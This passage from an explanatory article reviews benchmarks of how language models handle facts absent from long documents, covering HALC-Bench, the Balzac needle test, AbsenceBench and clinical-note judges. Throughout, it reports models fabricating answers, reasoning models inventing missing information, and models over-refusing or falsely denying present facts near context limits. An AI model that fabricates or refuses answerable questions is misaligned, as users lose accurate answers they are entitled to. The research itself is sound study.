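| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 77.9 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 250,000 | 38.2 | 33.8 | 27.9 | 33.3 |

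As of late November 2026, AIMultiple had not added later models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

The ranking compares models tested on contexts of different lengths. Kimi K2.6 is only two points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its context was a fifth as long. Some models in RIKER fabricated much more on longer contexts, so Kimi and MiniMax probably had an easier test. GPT-5.4 mini did worst even though its context was one of the shorter ones. Testing every model at 150,000 tokens as well would have made the scores comparable.

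Dilmegani found no correlation between the call's position and hallucination. The ten models that read the text in context averaged 84% with the call near the beginning, 81% in the middle and 80% near the end. The pattern varied by model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with the call in the middle, where Claude Opus 4.8 did worst. Each position seems to have had its own set of claims, since all 204 claims are different and the scores fit 68 claims per position. This makes the comparison rough, because one set may have been harder than the others.

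### How much a few claims matter

With 68 claims per position, one answer changes a score by about 1.5 points. (MiniMax's 92.4% is the only figure that isn't a multiple of 1/68. It fits 61 correct answers out of 66, as if two were missing.)

Overall, GPT-5.5 got 200 claims right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 197. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 points in Gemini's favor to 5 points in GPT-5.5's, so the test doesn't show which is better. Comparing the two models claim by claim could narrow the interval, but not by enough. Even if GPT-5.5's four errors were all on claims that Gemini also got wrong, the models would differ on only three claims, all in GPT-5.5's favor. If the models were equally accurate, three such differences would all favor the same model a quarter of the time by chance.

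Even these calculations assume the claims are independent. Dilmegani describes about 17 claims for each of 14 transcripts (which would make 238, not 204), so a model that has trouble with one transcript may get several claims about it wrong. Labeling errors also matter when the leaders' scores are this close. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) traces most of the failures it examined to annotation problems and warns against relying on margins below five points. The 34-claim gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is a much safer basis for a conclusion.

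### A model that always answers "not mentioned"

A model could score 100% on HALC-Bench by answering "not mentioned" every time. POPE and NoCha prevent this by balancing their correct answers. Some models do overuse this kind of answer. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested three models on scientific claims. "Not enough evidence" was the right answer for 50% of the claims, but two of the models gave it for 60% and 64%. This tendency would raise a model's score on HALC-Bench, but could only lower it on the study's SciFact claims, because the evidence supported or contradicted every one of them.

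Two companion tests from AIMultiple cover figures that the calls do contain, which HALC-Bench leaves out. In *RELC-Bench*, Dilmegani asked for 100 of these figures. VELC-Bench has 50 true claims and 50 false ones, whose numbers are off by 8% to 25%. A model that always answered "not mentioned" would score zero on both tests.

| Model | HALC-Bench: figure absent | RELC-Bench: find the figure | VELC-Bench: true or false claim |
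|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.1% | 94% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 92.2% | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.2% | 91% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.3% | 86% | 78% |

GPT-5.5's score on HALC-Bench is convincing because the model also found most of the figures that were there. Qwen's score is not convincing because, when the call was in the middle of the context, Qwen found only 17.6% of the figures in RELC-Bench but correctly answered "not mentioned" to 89.7% of HALC-Bench's claims. It probably failed to find the right passage in both tests, which led to correct answers only on HALC-Bench.

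GPT-5.4 mini has the opposite profile. It found 86% of the figures that were present but gave the right answer for only a third of the absent ones, the rate expected from random guessing among three answers. Its other scores show that it wasn't guessing at random, so it must have had a strong tendency to answer "yes" or "no" even when the call didn't cover the topic.

Scores on HALC-Bench and RELC-Bench are almost uncorrelated (about −0.1) across the nine models that read both tests in context. In RIKER, by contrast, models that were better at finding facts usually fabricated less. Nine models are too few to say much about models in general, but for these nine, the HALC-Bench score could not have been used in place of the RELC-Bench score, or vice versa.

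### Reading in context and searching with tools

Claude Fable 5's 100% measures a different kind of system. The other ten models received the documents in their contexts, while Fable received them as a file in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and searched it with tools. It could find Docusign's call by name, search it for "emissions" and read only a few passages, so most of the distractors may never have entered its context.

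Reading a long input in selected parts is a reasonable way to work. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a tool for this can handle an input of any length, and reports that leading models lose little or no accuracy when they keep their contexts short. But its long-input benchmarks mainly require a model to find and combine facts that are present, so the results may not carry over to questions about absent facts.

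Fable's score therefore doesn't show that the model itself is better than GPT-5.5 at resisting false claims. Testing Fable without the tools, or GPT-5.5 with them, would show how much the tools contribute. The lead is also only four claims, which could be due to chance, since four coin flips all land the same way one time in eight.

Search tools have a further advantage on this benchmark because the testers used a keyword search to decide which claims to keep. A model that runs a similar search and finds nothing will nearly always be right. If an executive had described emissions in words that neither search covered, the model would wrongly report that the call didn't mention them, and the benchmark would mark the answer correct. Even with its tools, Fable made some errors on figures that were present, failing to confirm five of the 50 true claims in VELC-Bench.

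## How instructions not to invent affect correct answers

Developers often add an instruction such as "Don't make it up" to a prompt that contains a document. This can reduce fabrication by making the model check the text more carefully, or by making it more likely to answer "not mentioned", in which case it will also deny things that are in the text. *Not All Needles Are Found* (Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, 2026) tested four models with and without such an instruction, using questions about facts that were in the document and facts that were not.

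### Thirty questions about a Balzac story

The story came from the first 38 novels of Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, about 2 million tokens. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili summarized sections of it to make shorter versions that still read as a continuous narrative. They then inserted invented facts that fit the story, unlike the sandwich recommendation in the usual needle-in-a-haystack test.

Each model received the story and 30 questions in one prompt, and replied with a list of 30 short answers. The published scores are consistent with ten questions each about facts stated outright, conclusions that follow from the facts, and things the story does not mention. A language model graded each answer as right or wrong against an answer key.

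The models were relatively cheap, fast ones from 2025. Their longest contexts were 1 million tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 272,000 for GPT-5 mini, 175,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 128,000 for DeepSeek V3.2. In the main test, the researchers put all the inserted facts in a single paragraph and placed it at ten depths in contexts of ten lengths, from 10% to 100% of each model's maximum. This made 100 batches per model for each prompt.

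### The two prompts

The standard prompt told the model that if the story did not state something, it should give "the most logical answer" that could be clearly inferred from the text. The second prompt kept that line and added one telling the model to answer "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the story neither stated nor implied the information. The added line ended with "Don't make it up."

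The added line therefore forbade invention and also gave the model an acceptable answer for missing facts. The standard prompt offered no such answer, so a model that guessed under it may have been following its instructions. A third prompt that offered "Not mentioned" without the prohibition would have shown which part of the line mattered.

An earlier set of long-context tests, Google DeepMind's Michelangelo (2024), included an "I don't know" task. It consisted of multiple-choice questions about a long text that contained the answers to only some of them. "I don't know" was always one of the options.

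### What each model gained and lost

The table covers the main test at all lengths. The accuracy figures average the two kinds of answerable question.

| Model | Fabrication, standard prompt | Fabrication, with instruction | Accuracy on answerable questions, standard prompt | Accuracy on answerable questions, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.5% | 13.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
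| GPT-5 mini | 25.9% | 10.2% | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.8% | 17.6% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.3% | 8.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call the loss of correct answers a "safety tax", but in this test only GPT-5 mini lost many. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell by a third with almost no loss of correct answers. The instruction made little difference to Gemini or Claude, although both still fabricated answers to more than one in eight questions about missing facts.

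The grading counted false denials the same as any other wrong answer. The researchers attribute GPT-5 mini's losses to replies of "Not mentioned", which is plausible because its accuracy on answerable questions fell in the same long contexts where it fabricated less. The worst results came when the context was longer than about 60% of the model's maximum and the paragraph was in the middle or later.

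### Fewer fabrications and fewer correct answers

At its full length of 272,000 tokens, GPT-5 mini answered ten batches with each prompt, or 300 questions.

| GPT-5 mini at 272,000 tokens | Standard prompt | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the story had the answer (of 200) | 177 | 140 |
| Correct when it did not (of 100) | 73 | 90 |
| Fabrications (of 100) | 27 | 10 |
| All correct answers (of 300) | 250 (83%) | 230 (77%) |

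With the instruction, the model made 17 fewer fabrications but also gave 37 fewer correct answers, so its overall accuracy fell even though its fabrication rate dropped by more than half. Over all ten lengths, however, it made 157 fewer fabrications and gave 98 fewer correct answers, so its overall accuracy rose from 89% to 91%.

These totals depend on the mix of questions, a third of which were about missing facts. At the full length, the instruction would have raised overall accuracy only if more than about 52% of the questions had been about missing facts. Over all lengths, the threshold is about 24%.

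The full-length result is also less certain than it would be with 300 independent questions. All the facts were in one paragraph, so a model that missed it could lose all 20 answerable questions in a batch. The 37 lost answers could have come from as few as two of the ten batches.

### Facts scattered through the story

In a second test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili spread ten sentences of facts through the story at each model's full length, using nine patterns named after statistical distributions. The uniform pattern spread the facts evenly, the exponential pattern put most of them near the start, and the normal and Lorentzian patterns put most near the middle. Each model answered one batch per pattern with each prompt.

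Scattering the facts made the questions harder for every model. With the standard prompt, Claude answered 58% of the answerable questions correctly when the facts were in one paragraph and 26% when they were scattered. GPT-5 mini fell from 89% to 73%, Gemini from 99% to 84%, and DeepSeek from 96% to 88%. The table gives totals across the nine patterns.

| Model | Correct of 180 answerable, standard prompt | Correct of 180 answerable, with instruction | Fabrications of 90, standard prompt | Fabrications of 90, with instruction |
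|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 152 | 153 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 132 | 93 | 27 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 39 | 15 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 159 | 148 | 4 | 1 |

Here the instruction reduced fabrication for all four models, but all except Gemini also gave fewer correct answers. A few batches account for much of the change. For example, in the exponential pattern, Claude fabricated seven times with the standard prompt and once with the instruction, and that drop accounts for most of its improvement.

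Two batches account for 24 of the 39 correct answers GPT-5 mini lost with the instruction. In both the normal pattern and one called "Rayleigh flipped", it got 12 of the 20 answerable questions right with the standard prompt. With the instruction, it got none right and fabricated nothing. In the Lorentzian pattern, it got none right with either prompt, so the instruction can't have caused that result.

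Ebrahimzadeh and Salili suggest that the model's safety filters may treat a dense cluster of facts as noise. The main test is evidence against this. Its facts were packed even more densely, into one paragraph, yet GPT-5 mini still answered 89% of the answerable questions correctly at full length with the standard prompt. Placing facts in the middle of the story seems a likelier cause of the errors. In the main test, the model's accuracy was close to 100% when the paragraph was near the start or end and about 80% when it was halfway through. Because the model wrote all 30 answers in one reply, earlier answers of "Not mentioned" may also have made it more likely to repeat that answer. Asking the questions one at a time, with several random placements for each pattern, would test both explanations.

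### Other instructions and newer models

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a similar drawback in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was missing, they never answered a question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-5 mini seems to be cautious even without a document. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a closed-book test of general knowledge, it declined about half of the questions.

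In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They gave each model five questions and one shared list of options that lacked two of the correct answers. The prompt allowed the model to answer "none". They then asked the same questions separately, with "none of these" listed as an option. In the table, a false denial is an answer of "none" when the correct option was listed.

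| Model | Fabrication, shared list | Fabrication, "none" printed | False denial, shared list | False denial, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17% | 10% | 20% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 28% | 12% | 14% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 24% | 5% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 99% | 52% | 0% | 11% |

All 11 models fabricated less when "none of these" was one of the printed options. Ten also made more false denials, but Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the 11, made fewer. The shared list containing that option was also longer, with about 18 options instead of four, so the printed option may not explain the whole change.

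Some newer models hardly fabricate but still refuse too often. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on a generated book about 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, received contexts of up to 512,000 tokens. None of the models invented an answer to any of 5,760 absence probes, but as contexts approached a model's limit, outright refusals rose from zero to between 79% and 90%.

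The perfect record means little in the longest contexts, where the models refused so many questions. It is more impressive in contexts up to at least 64,000 tokens, where the models also correctly answered nearly all the questions about facts that were in the text.

### When a relevant passage lacks the answer

An instruction to answer "not mentioned" helps only if the model notices that the answer is missing, which is harder when the text is about the right subject. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied such cases in systems that search for passages and give them to a model with the question. They call a context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question, whether or not that answer is true. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for working out which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context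 becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Applying the definition does not require knowing the correct answer, so a model can apply it to new questions. Joren and colleagues labeled 115 question-context pairs by hand, then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched theirs on 93% of the pairs. Checking whether the context contained the known correct answer matched their labels on 81%.

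They used these labels to sort questions from three existing datasets, with contexts of up to 6,000 tokens. In MuSiQue, one of the three, the context was insufficient for 55% of the questions. Adding context generally raised accuracy but made models less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without context and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 19%. Part of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer once it has the answer.

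The fall is harmful when the added text does not contain the answer. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), two of the researchers, report that Google's Gemma answered 10% of questions wrongly with no context and 66% with insufficient context. They suggest that any context makes a model more confident. If the 10% figure covers all the questions, part of the gap may come from harder questions being more likely to have insufficient context. The rise is still too large to ignore, so a search system that finds a paragraph about security deposits could leave a tenant worse informed about pet deposits than one that finds nothing.

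Always abstaining when the context is insufficient would also eliminate some correct answers. Models correctly answered 35% to 62% of such questions, and Joren and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall from training. Those answers are useful when the question is about general knowledge, but a correct guess about what a lease contains is still unsupported.

The method would need more testing on long documents. One of the labeling models, FLAMe, could process only short texts, so the researchers split each context into pieces of 1,600 tokens and labeled the whole context sufficient if any piece was. A context of 128,000 tokens would have 80 pieces, each with its own chance of being wrongly labeled sufficient. Splitting would also miss answers that combine facts from two pieces.

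### Does reasoning training help models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the user asks how much medicine to give it. Others have false premises, depend on opinion or have no known answer. The datasets also include answerable questions, so the test can detect too much abstention as well as too little.

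Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning training by comparing two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On questions where the models should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average. They were worse at abstaining even in mathematics and science, where they were better at questions that had answers. Some made up the missing information to reach a solution.

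Letting one of these models, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged on one mathematics dataset and reduced it on another. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards confident answers too heavily. Kalai and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks encourage guessing.

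A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate). But precision can stay high while false denials increase. Suppose a model declines 50 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, and a new prompt raises these numbers to 90 and 10. Precision falls only from 91% to 90%, but the model declines twice as many answerable questions.

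Later research supports the result for small open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The gap between how well the models answered and how well they abstained was larger in the reasoning versions, even though the prompt included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain if so. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued reasoning.

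Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with a reward for correct answers and correct abstentions and a penalty for reasoning past that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, and the reasoning became 44% shorter. The damage therefore isn't inherent in reasoning, at least on short questions. (They excluded any longer than 2,048 tokens.)

Results for other recent models are mixed. In RIKER, reasoning reduced fabrication for GPT-5.4 but increased it for Qwen3.6 27B. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with unanswerable questions about videos, also found that reasoning helped one model abstain and hindered another, and concluded that the effect depends on how developers trained the models to reason. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini had to recognize that a reported software bug did not exist. It correctly left the code alone 61.5% of the time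 at the lowest reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error and smaller than the effect of changing the prompt.

### How cautious should a model be?

Researchers disagree about whether missed or needless abstentions deserve more attention. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on missed abstentions because the models they tested seldom abstained needlessly. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili warn against models that are faithful but "functionally paralyzed", and *KGHaluBench* warns that too much abstention severely limits a model's usefulness. Joren and colleagues' system uses the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and abstains when that risk passes a threshold the user sets. They suggest a strict setting for medicine and a permissive one for creative work.

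The right setting depends on how often people ask about missing things and on what each error costs. Suppose a share *a* of questions are about absent things, and a fabrication is *c* times as costly as a false denial. If an instruction lowers the fabrication rate by *F* and raises the false denial rate by *D*, it reduces the total cost when

*c* > [(1 − *a*) / *a*] × (*D* / *F*).

For GPT-5 mini at its full length, *F* was 17 points and *D* was about 18.5, assuming every lost answer was a false denial. If one question in ten is about something absent, the instruction is worth using only if a fabrication is at least about ten times as harmful as a false denial. Using the averages over all lengths, a fabrication needs to be only three times as harmful.

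Neither error matters much in a casual query about a novel, and a user may prefer a model that usually attempts an answer. Errors matter more in a legal search, but a more cautious model isn't always better there. A lawyer can ask for the text of a clause and quickly discover that the model invented it. If the model wrongly reports that a contract has no termination fee, the lawyer may have to read the whole contract to find the mistake. A firm that checks every quotation might therefore prefer a less cautious model than a firm that passes answers directly to clients would.

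A tester can't know how much each kind of error matters to every user, so a test should report both error rates, as *RefusalBench* (2025) does for more than 30 model versions answering from supplied text. It should also give the exact prompt, because the format can change which error is more common. In the multiple-choice test by Eltahir and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash fabricated twice as often as it made false denials in one format, and did the reverse in the other.

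## Finding what has been removed from a document: AbsenceBench

In *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), the model receives a complete document and an edited copy, and must list the lines missing from the copy. It isn't told what to look for, as it would be in an existence question about, say, a pet deposit. The task is designed as the reverse of needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model looks for something added.

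### Poems, number sequences and pull requests

The 4,302 examples come from three domains, which are poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a piece of software). The poems have 100 to 1,000 lines. The sequences are lists of evenly spaced numbers in ascending, descending or random order. The pull requests have 10 to 200 added or deleted lines each.

The researchers removed about 10% of the lines or numbers at random. In pull requests, they removed only changed lines that appeared once. For poetry, they presented the edited copy as a student's recitation and asked the model which lines the student missed. The original documents average 2,700 tokens and the full prompts about 5,000, far less than a novel or a set of leases. The task requires no understanding of the text, and a short program could do it perfectly by comparing the original and the edited copy line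 by line.

The score is F1, which POPE also uses. Here it works out as

F1 = 2 × removed lines listed / (all lines listed + all lines removed).

Suppose a poem has 200 lines and the researchers remove 20. A model lists 18 lines, 15 of which are among the missing ones. Its precision is 15/18 (83%), its recall is 15/20 (75%), and its F1 is 30/38 (79%). A model that copied out the whole poem would list every missing line, so its recall would be 100%, but its F1 would be only 18%.

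### The 2025 results

Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without reasoning, or "thinking". The table shows some of the F1 scores.

| Model | Average | Sequences | Poems | Pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 71.2 | 95.4 | 87.3 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 69.6 | 96.0 | 72.7 | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 91.4 | 73.5 | 35.7 |
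| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 85.2 | 79.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 54.3 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 48.1 | 38.4 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.4 | 45.4 | 19.0 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7 | 21.9 | 4.9 | 17.3 |

No model scored above 40 on pull requests, even though the two leading models scored over 95 on sequences. On poems, Qwen2.5 72B did about as well as a model that copied out everything, and Mixtral did much worse. Thinking raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but Gemini's thinking was nearly six times as long as the original document. Fu and colleagues suspect that models reconstruct the document to find the gaps.

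In a second set of examples, the share of missing lines varied from none to half. Models generally scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered gaps interrupt a model more often, whereas a long gap lets it copy several lines in a row. But F1 would fall as fewer lines were missing even if the model judged each line equally well. If a model lists 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists 5% of the others, its F1 is 86 when half the lines are missing, 71 when a tenth are and 24 when one in a hundred is. As with the property manager's files, false reports outnumber correct ones when what is being detected is rare.

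### A rerun with Claude 4 Sonnet

The leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had Gemini 2.5 Flash in first place in June 2026. A newer result comes from *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote new code for published benchmarks. Claude 4 Sonnet, run on 3,278 AbsenceBench examples with the original prompts, scored 98.6 on poems, 100 on sequences and 44.7 on pull requests.

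Claude scored low on pull requests because it listed too many lines. It found 99.9% of the missing lines, but it named about 13 lines per pull request when fewer than four were missing. With a more general prompt, it listed 26 lines and its score fell to 23.4. Because the original prompt directed the model to changed lines, many of the extra ones were probably unchanged code. If those lines were still in the edited copy, listing them as missing was a kind of false denial.

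Part of the improvement over Claude 3.7 may come from how the researchers ran the test. In their first full run with the original prompts, the F1 over all examples was 71.3. They then split the work into smaller batches, checked that each had the right number of rows in the right order, and reran some of them, which raised the F1 to 96.1. They checked the format of the output rather than the answers, so this should not have favored runs that scored well by chance, but the procedure still differs from the original. Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, so neither set of scores shows how the best models of late 2026 would do.

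### Insertions are easier to find than omissions

For a closer comparison with needle-in-a-haystack tests, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and pull requests, as often as they had removed lines, and asked three models to find them. On poems, all three models scored about 99.5 on insertions. On omissions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8 and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2. On pull requests, the models scored at least 86.2 on insertions and no more than 35.7 on omissions. The average difference was about 57 points.

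This comparison exaggerates how much harder omissions are to find than additions. A line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem or a block of code, so a model can find it without comparing the two copies, which it can't do for a missing line. A stricter control would use the same pairs of texts but present the shorter copy as the original and ask which lines someone had added. The correct answers would be the same lines, so any remaining difference would depend on the direction of the comparison rather than on how conspicuous the lines were.

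### The attention-gap explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism that transformer models, the standard kind of language model, use to draw information from a text. At each step, the model forms a query and compares it with a key for every token it has read. In the standard version, the weight it gives to token *i* is

exp(*q*·*kᵢ* / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*kⱼ* / √*d*),

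where *q* is the query, *kᵢ* is the key for token *i*, and *d* is the number of entries in each key. Every term in the sum belongs to a token in the text. A removed line has no tokens in the edited copy, so there is no key at the gap for a query to match. The weights always add up to 1, so the model will attend to something else even when nothing matches well.

To test this idea, the researchers marked each place where they had removed a line, using either the phrase "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of ten underscores.

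| Average F1 | No marker | Underscores | "Missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2 | 54.5 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5 | 46.5 | 52.1 |

The markers raised scores by 35.7% on average. That is a relative increase across both versions, equal to about 16 points of F1.

The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show how many lines are missing and where. The model then only has to find the neighboring lines in the original and copy what lies between them, which would make the task easier for a human reader too. Researchers could separate the two effects by adding decoy markers where nothing is missing, or by measuring attention directly. Fu and colleagues did neither, and they call their account an initial hypothesis.

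The missing line also still has attention keys in the original copy, and the model has to notice that the line has no match in the edited copy. Claude 4 Sonnet did this almost perfectly on poems and sequences, so the attention mechanism does not rule out success on texts of this length. Finding the gaps does not explain all the difficulty either, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 64.9 on pull requests even with the gaps marked.

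### Omissions in clinical notes

In AbsenceBench, anything in the original but not in the copy counts as missing. Most real omissions are harder to define. A doctor's note is much shorter than the conversation it records, so it rightly leaves out most of what the patient said, and a checker has to decide which omissions matter.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in clinical notes that AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. They cite three earlier audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. Companies often check such notes with an AI judge, a second model that reads the transcript and the note to look for problems.

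The researchers made 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs, they removed a fact that the transcript established. In the other 202, they added or altered something. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the clean one, counting a tie as half. A judge that guessed would get 0.50.

Eight simple judge designs, all using the same GPT model, scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. In four designs, the model was instructed only to check that the transcript supported the note, so these designs were likely to miss omissions. The four in which it also had to check for missing information did little better, at 0.54 to 0.63. The pattern also held for two of the designs with a Gemini model as the judge.

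The table compares two of those four designs with two methods that first list the facts in the transcript. "Flagged" is the share of notes that the judge marked as faulty when given each note without a clean version for comparison.

| Judge | Added or altered facts | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no verdict, eight votes | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42% | 32% |
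| Score out of 10, eight votes | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8% | 7% |
| One prompt that lists the facts first, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.67 | 37% | 6% |
| Separate check of each listed fact | 0.66 | 0.80 | 25% | 3% |

The first two judges flagged clean notes almost as often as notes with omissions. The last method turns the search for omissions into a series of existence questions. One model call extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note, and the judge then checks whether the note contains each one. The method flags a note if a critical fact, such as a drug allergy, is absent. It did badly on added and altered facts because a note with an invented symptom can still contain every fact on the list, so it needs a separate check for fabrication.

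A further experiment on a smaller set of pairs tested which part of the method helped. The plain judge scored 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63, while asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Letting the plain judge reason at length raised its result from 0.57 to 0.67, but also widened the gap between omissions and other errors.

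The researchers also built the benchmark by listing facts, which might favor a judge that works the same way. A second recipe, with different prompts and its own list, scored 0.80 on the same pairs, so the advantage isn't specific to one pipeline. The study comes from Composo, whose own production judge scored only 0.52 on omissions. A physician sided with the fact-checking method in all ten disputed cases, but this is weaker support than an independent review because the physician was also one of the paper's authors.

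The researchers also ran the methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes. The single prompt that lists facts first flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those in which reviewers had confirmed no error. After the researchers reset its threshold, these rates fell to 32% and 5%.

In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught a quarter to a third of planted omissions and about the same share of factual errors. Reviewers can therefore miss many omissions without having the bias that Fox and colleagues found in AI judges. The earlier study used different materials and a different task, so it doesn't show whether physicians would do better on these notes.

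### Facts that survive elsewhere in a note

The researchers had difficulty removing facts completely. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check by other models. Most of the others failed because the fact was still in the note in another form or the text no longer read naturally. Anyone who makes absence probes by deletion faces the same problem.

Fox and colleagues discarded the failed attempts, but they also made a separate set of partial removals that deliberately left a trace of the fact. In one kind, they deleted the main statement of a fact, such as a finding in the examination section, but left a restatement elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. The separate fact check flagged none of these 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four.

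In these cases, "present" would be the correct answer to an existence question about the whole note. The error is that the fact is no longer where a doctor would expect to read it. To detect this error, a judge would need to check each section separately, for example by asking whether the examination section mentions the finding.

### Does one failure predict the other?

AbsenceBench scores do not seem to reliably predict fabrication rates. Llama 4 Maverick outscored Qwen3 235B on AbsenceBench, averaging 40 to Qwen's 23, but it had a higher fabrication rate at 32,000 tokens in Roig's March 2026 study. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the studies may have used different versions of Qwen. A proper test would give many models both tasks on the same documents.

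The clinical study offers better evidence because it kept the judge model and the notes the same. A model that could barely tell whether anything was missing did much better when it had to decide whether particular facts were there. So a model that fails to discover a gap won't necessarily do as badly on existence questions.

Success at finding gaps may not carry over to existence questions either. A model can compare two copies of a lease line by line without interpreting them. To answer a question about a pet deposit, it has to recognize an "animal surcharge" as the same thing and reject a nearby security deposit. The attention-gap explanation also fits existence questions less well, because the question gives the model something to match, and matching the wrong passage can produce a fabrication.

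*Knowing What's Missing* (2025) proposes a way to find what a text lacks when there is no original for comparison. A model suggests several times what information needed to answer a question might be missing from the text. The system then settles on one suggestion and checks it against the text. This works only if the model's suggestions include the information that is actually missing.

A model may also notice a gap without reporting it, as Kirichenko and colleagues found with reasoning models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) trained two such models with reinforcement learning. They became better at both noticing missing information and declining to answer, but they still noticed it more often than they declined.

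A model that correctly finds no mention of a subject may still draw the wrong conclusion from its absence. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) treats drawing the right conclusion as a separate ability, and borrows a distinction from database research between treating missing facts as false and treating them as unknown. If a lease says that it lists every charge and doesn't mention a pet deposit, the tenant doesn't owe one. Without that statement, the reader can't tell from the lease's silence whether the tenant owes one.

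## Questions about a document that was never supplied

A tenant might write "What does the attached lease say about pets?" and forget to attach the lease. Anthropic's 2023 *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* gives a similar example of hallucination, in which someone asks Claude to summarize a document that isn't there and Claude begins a summary. The correct reply is that the document is missing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published tests of this error in system cards, the reports that developers release with new models.

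### The long-document results for Claude 2.1

The 2023 appendix also covers documents that the model did receive. Claude 2.1 could read 200,000 tokens, twice as many as Claude 2 at its launch. On Anthropic's internal test of long documents, it gave 30% fewer incorrect answers than Claude 2. It also wrongly concluded that a document supported a claim only a quarter to a third as often, a measure close to a fabrication rate.

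Anthropic published only the ratio, which could describe a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. It gave no false denial rate either, so Claude 2.1 may have read more accurately or just answered "unsupported" more often. The drop in incorrect answers doesn't show which, because abstaining also reduces wrong answers, and Claude 2.1 abstained much more than Claude 2.0 on questions from memory. Anthropic described these tests as being in early development.

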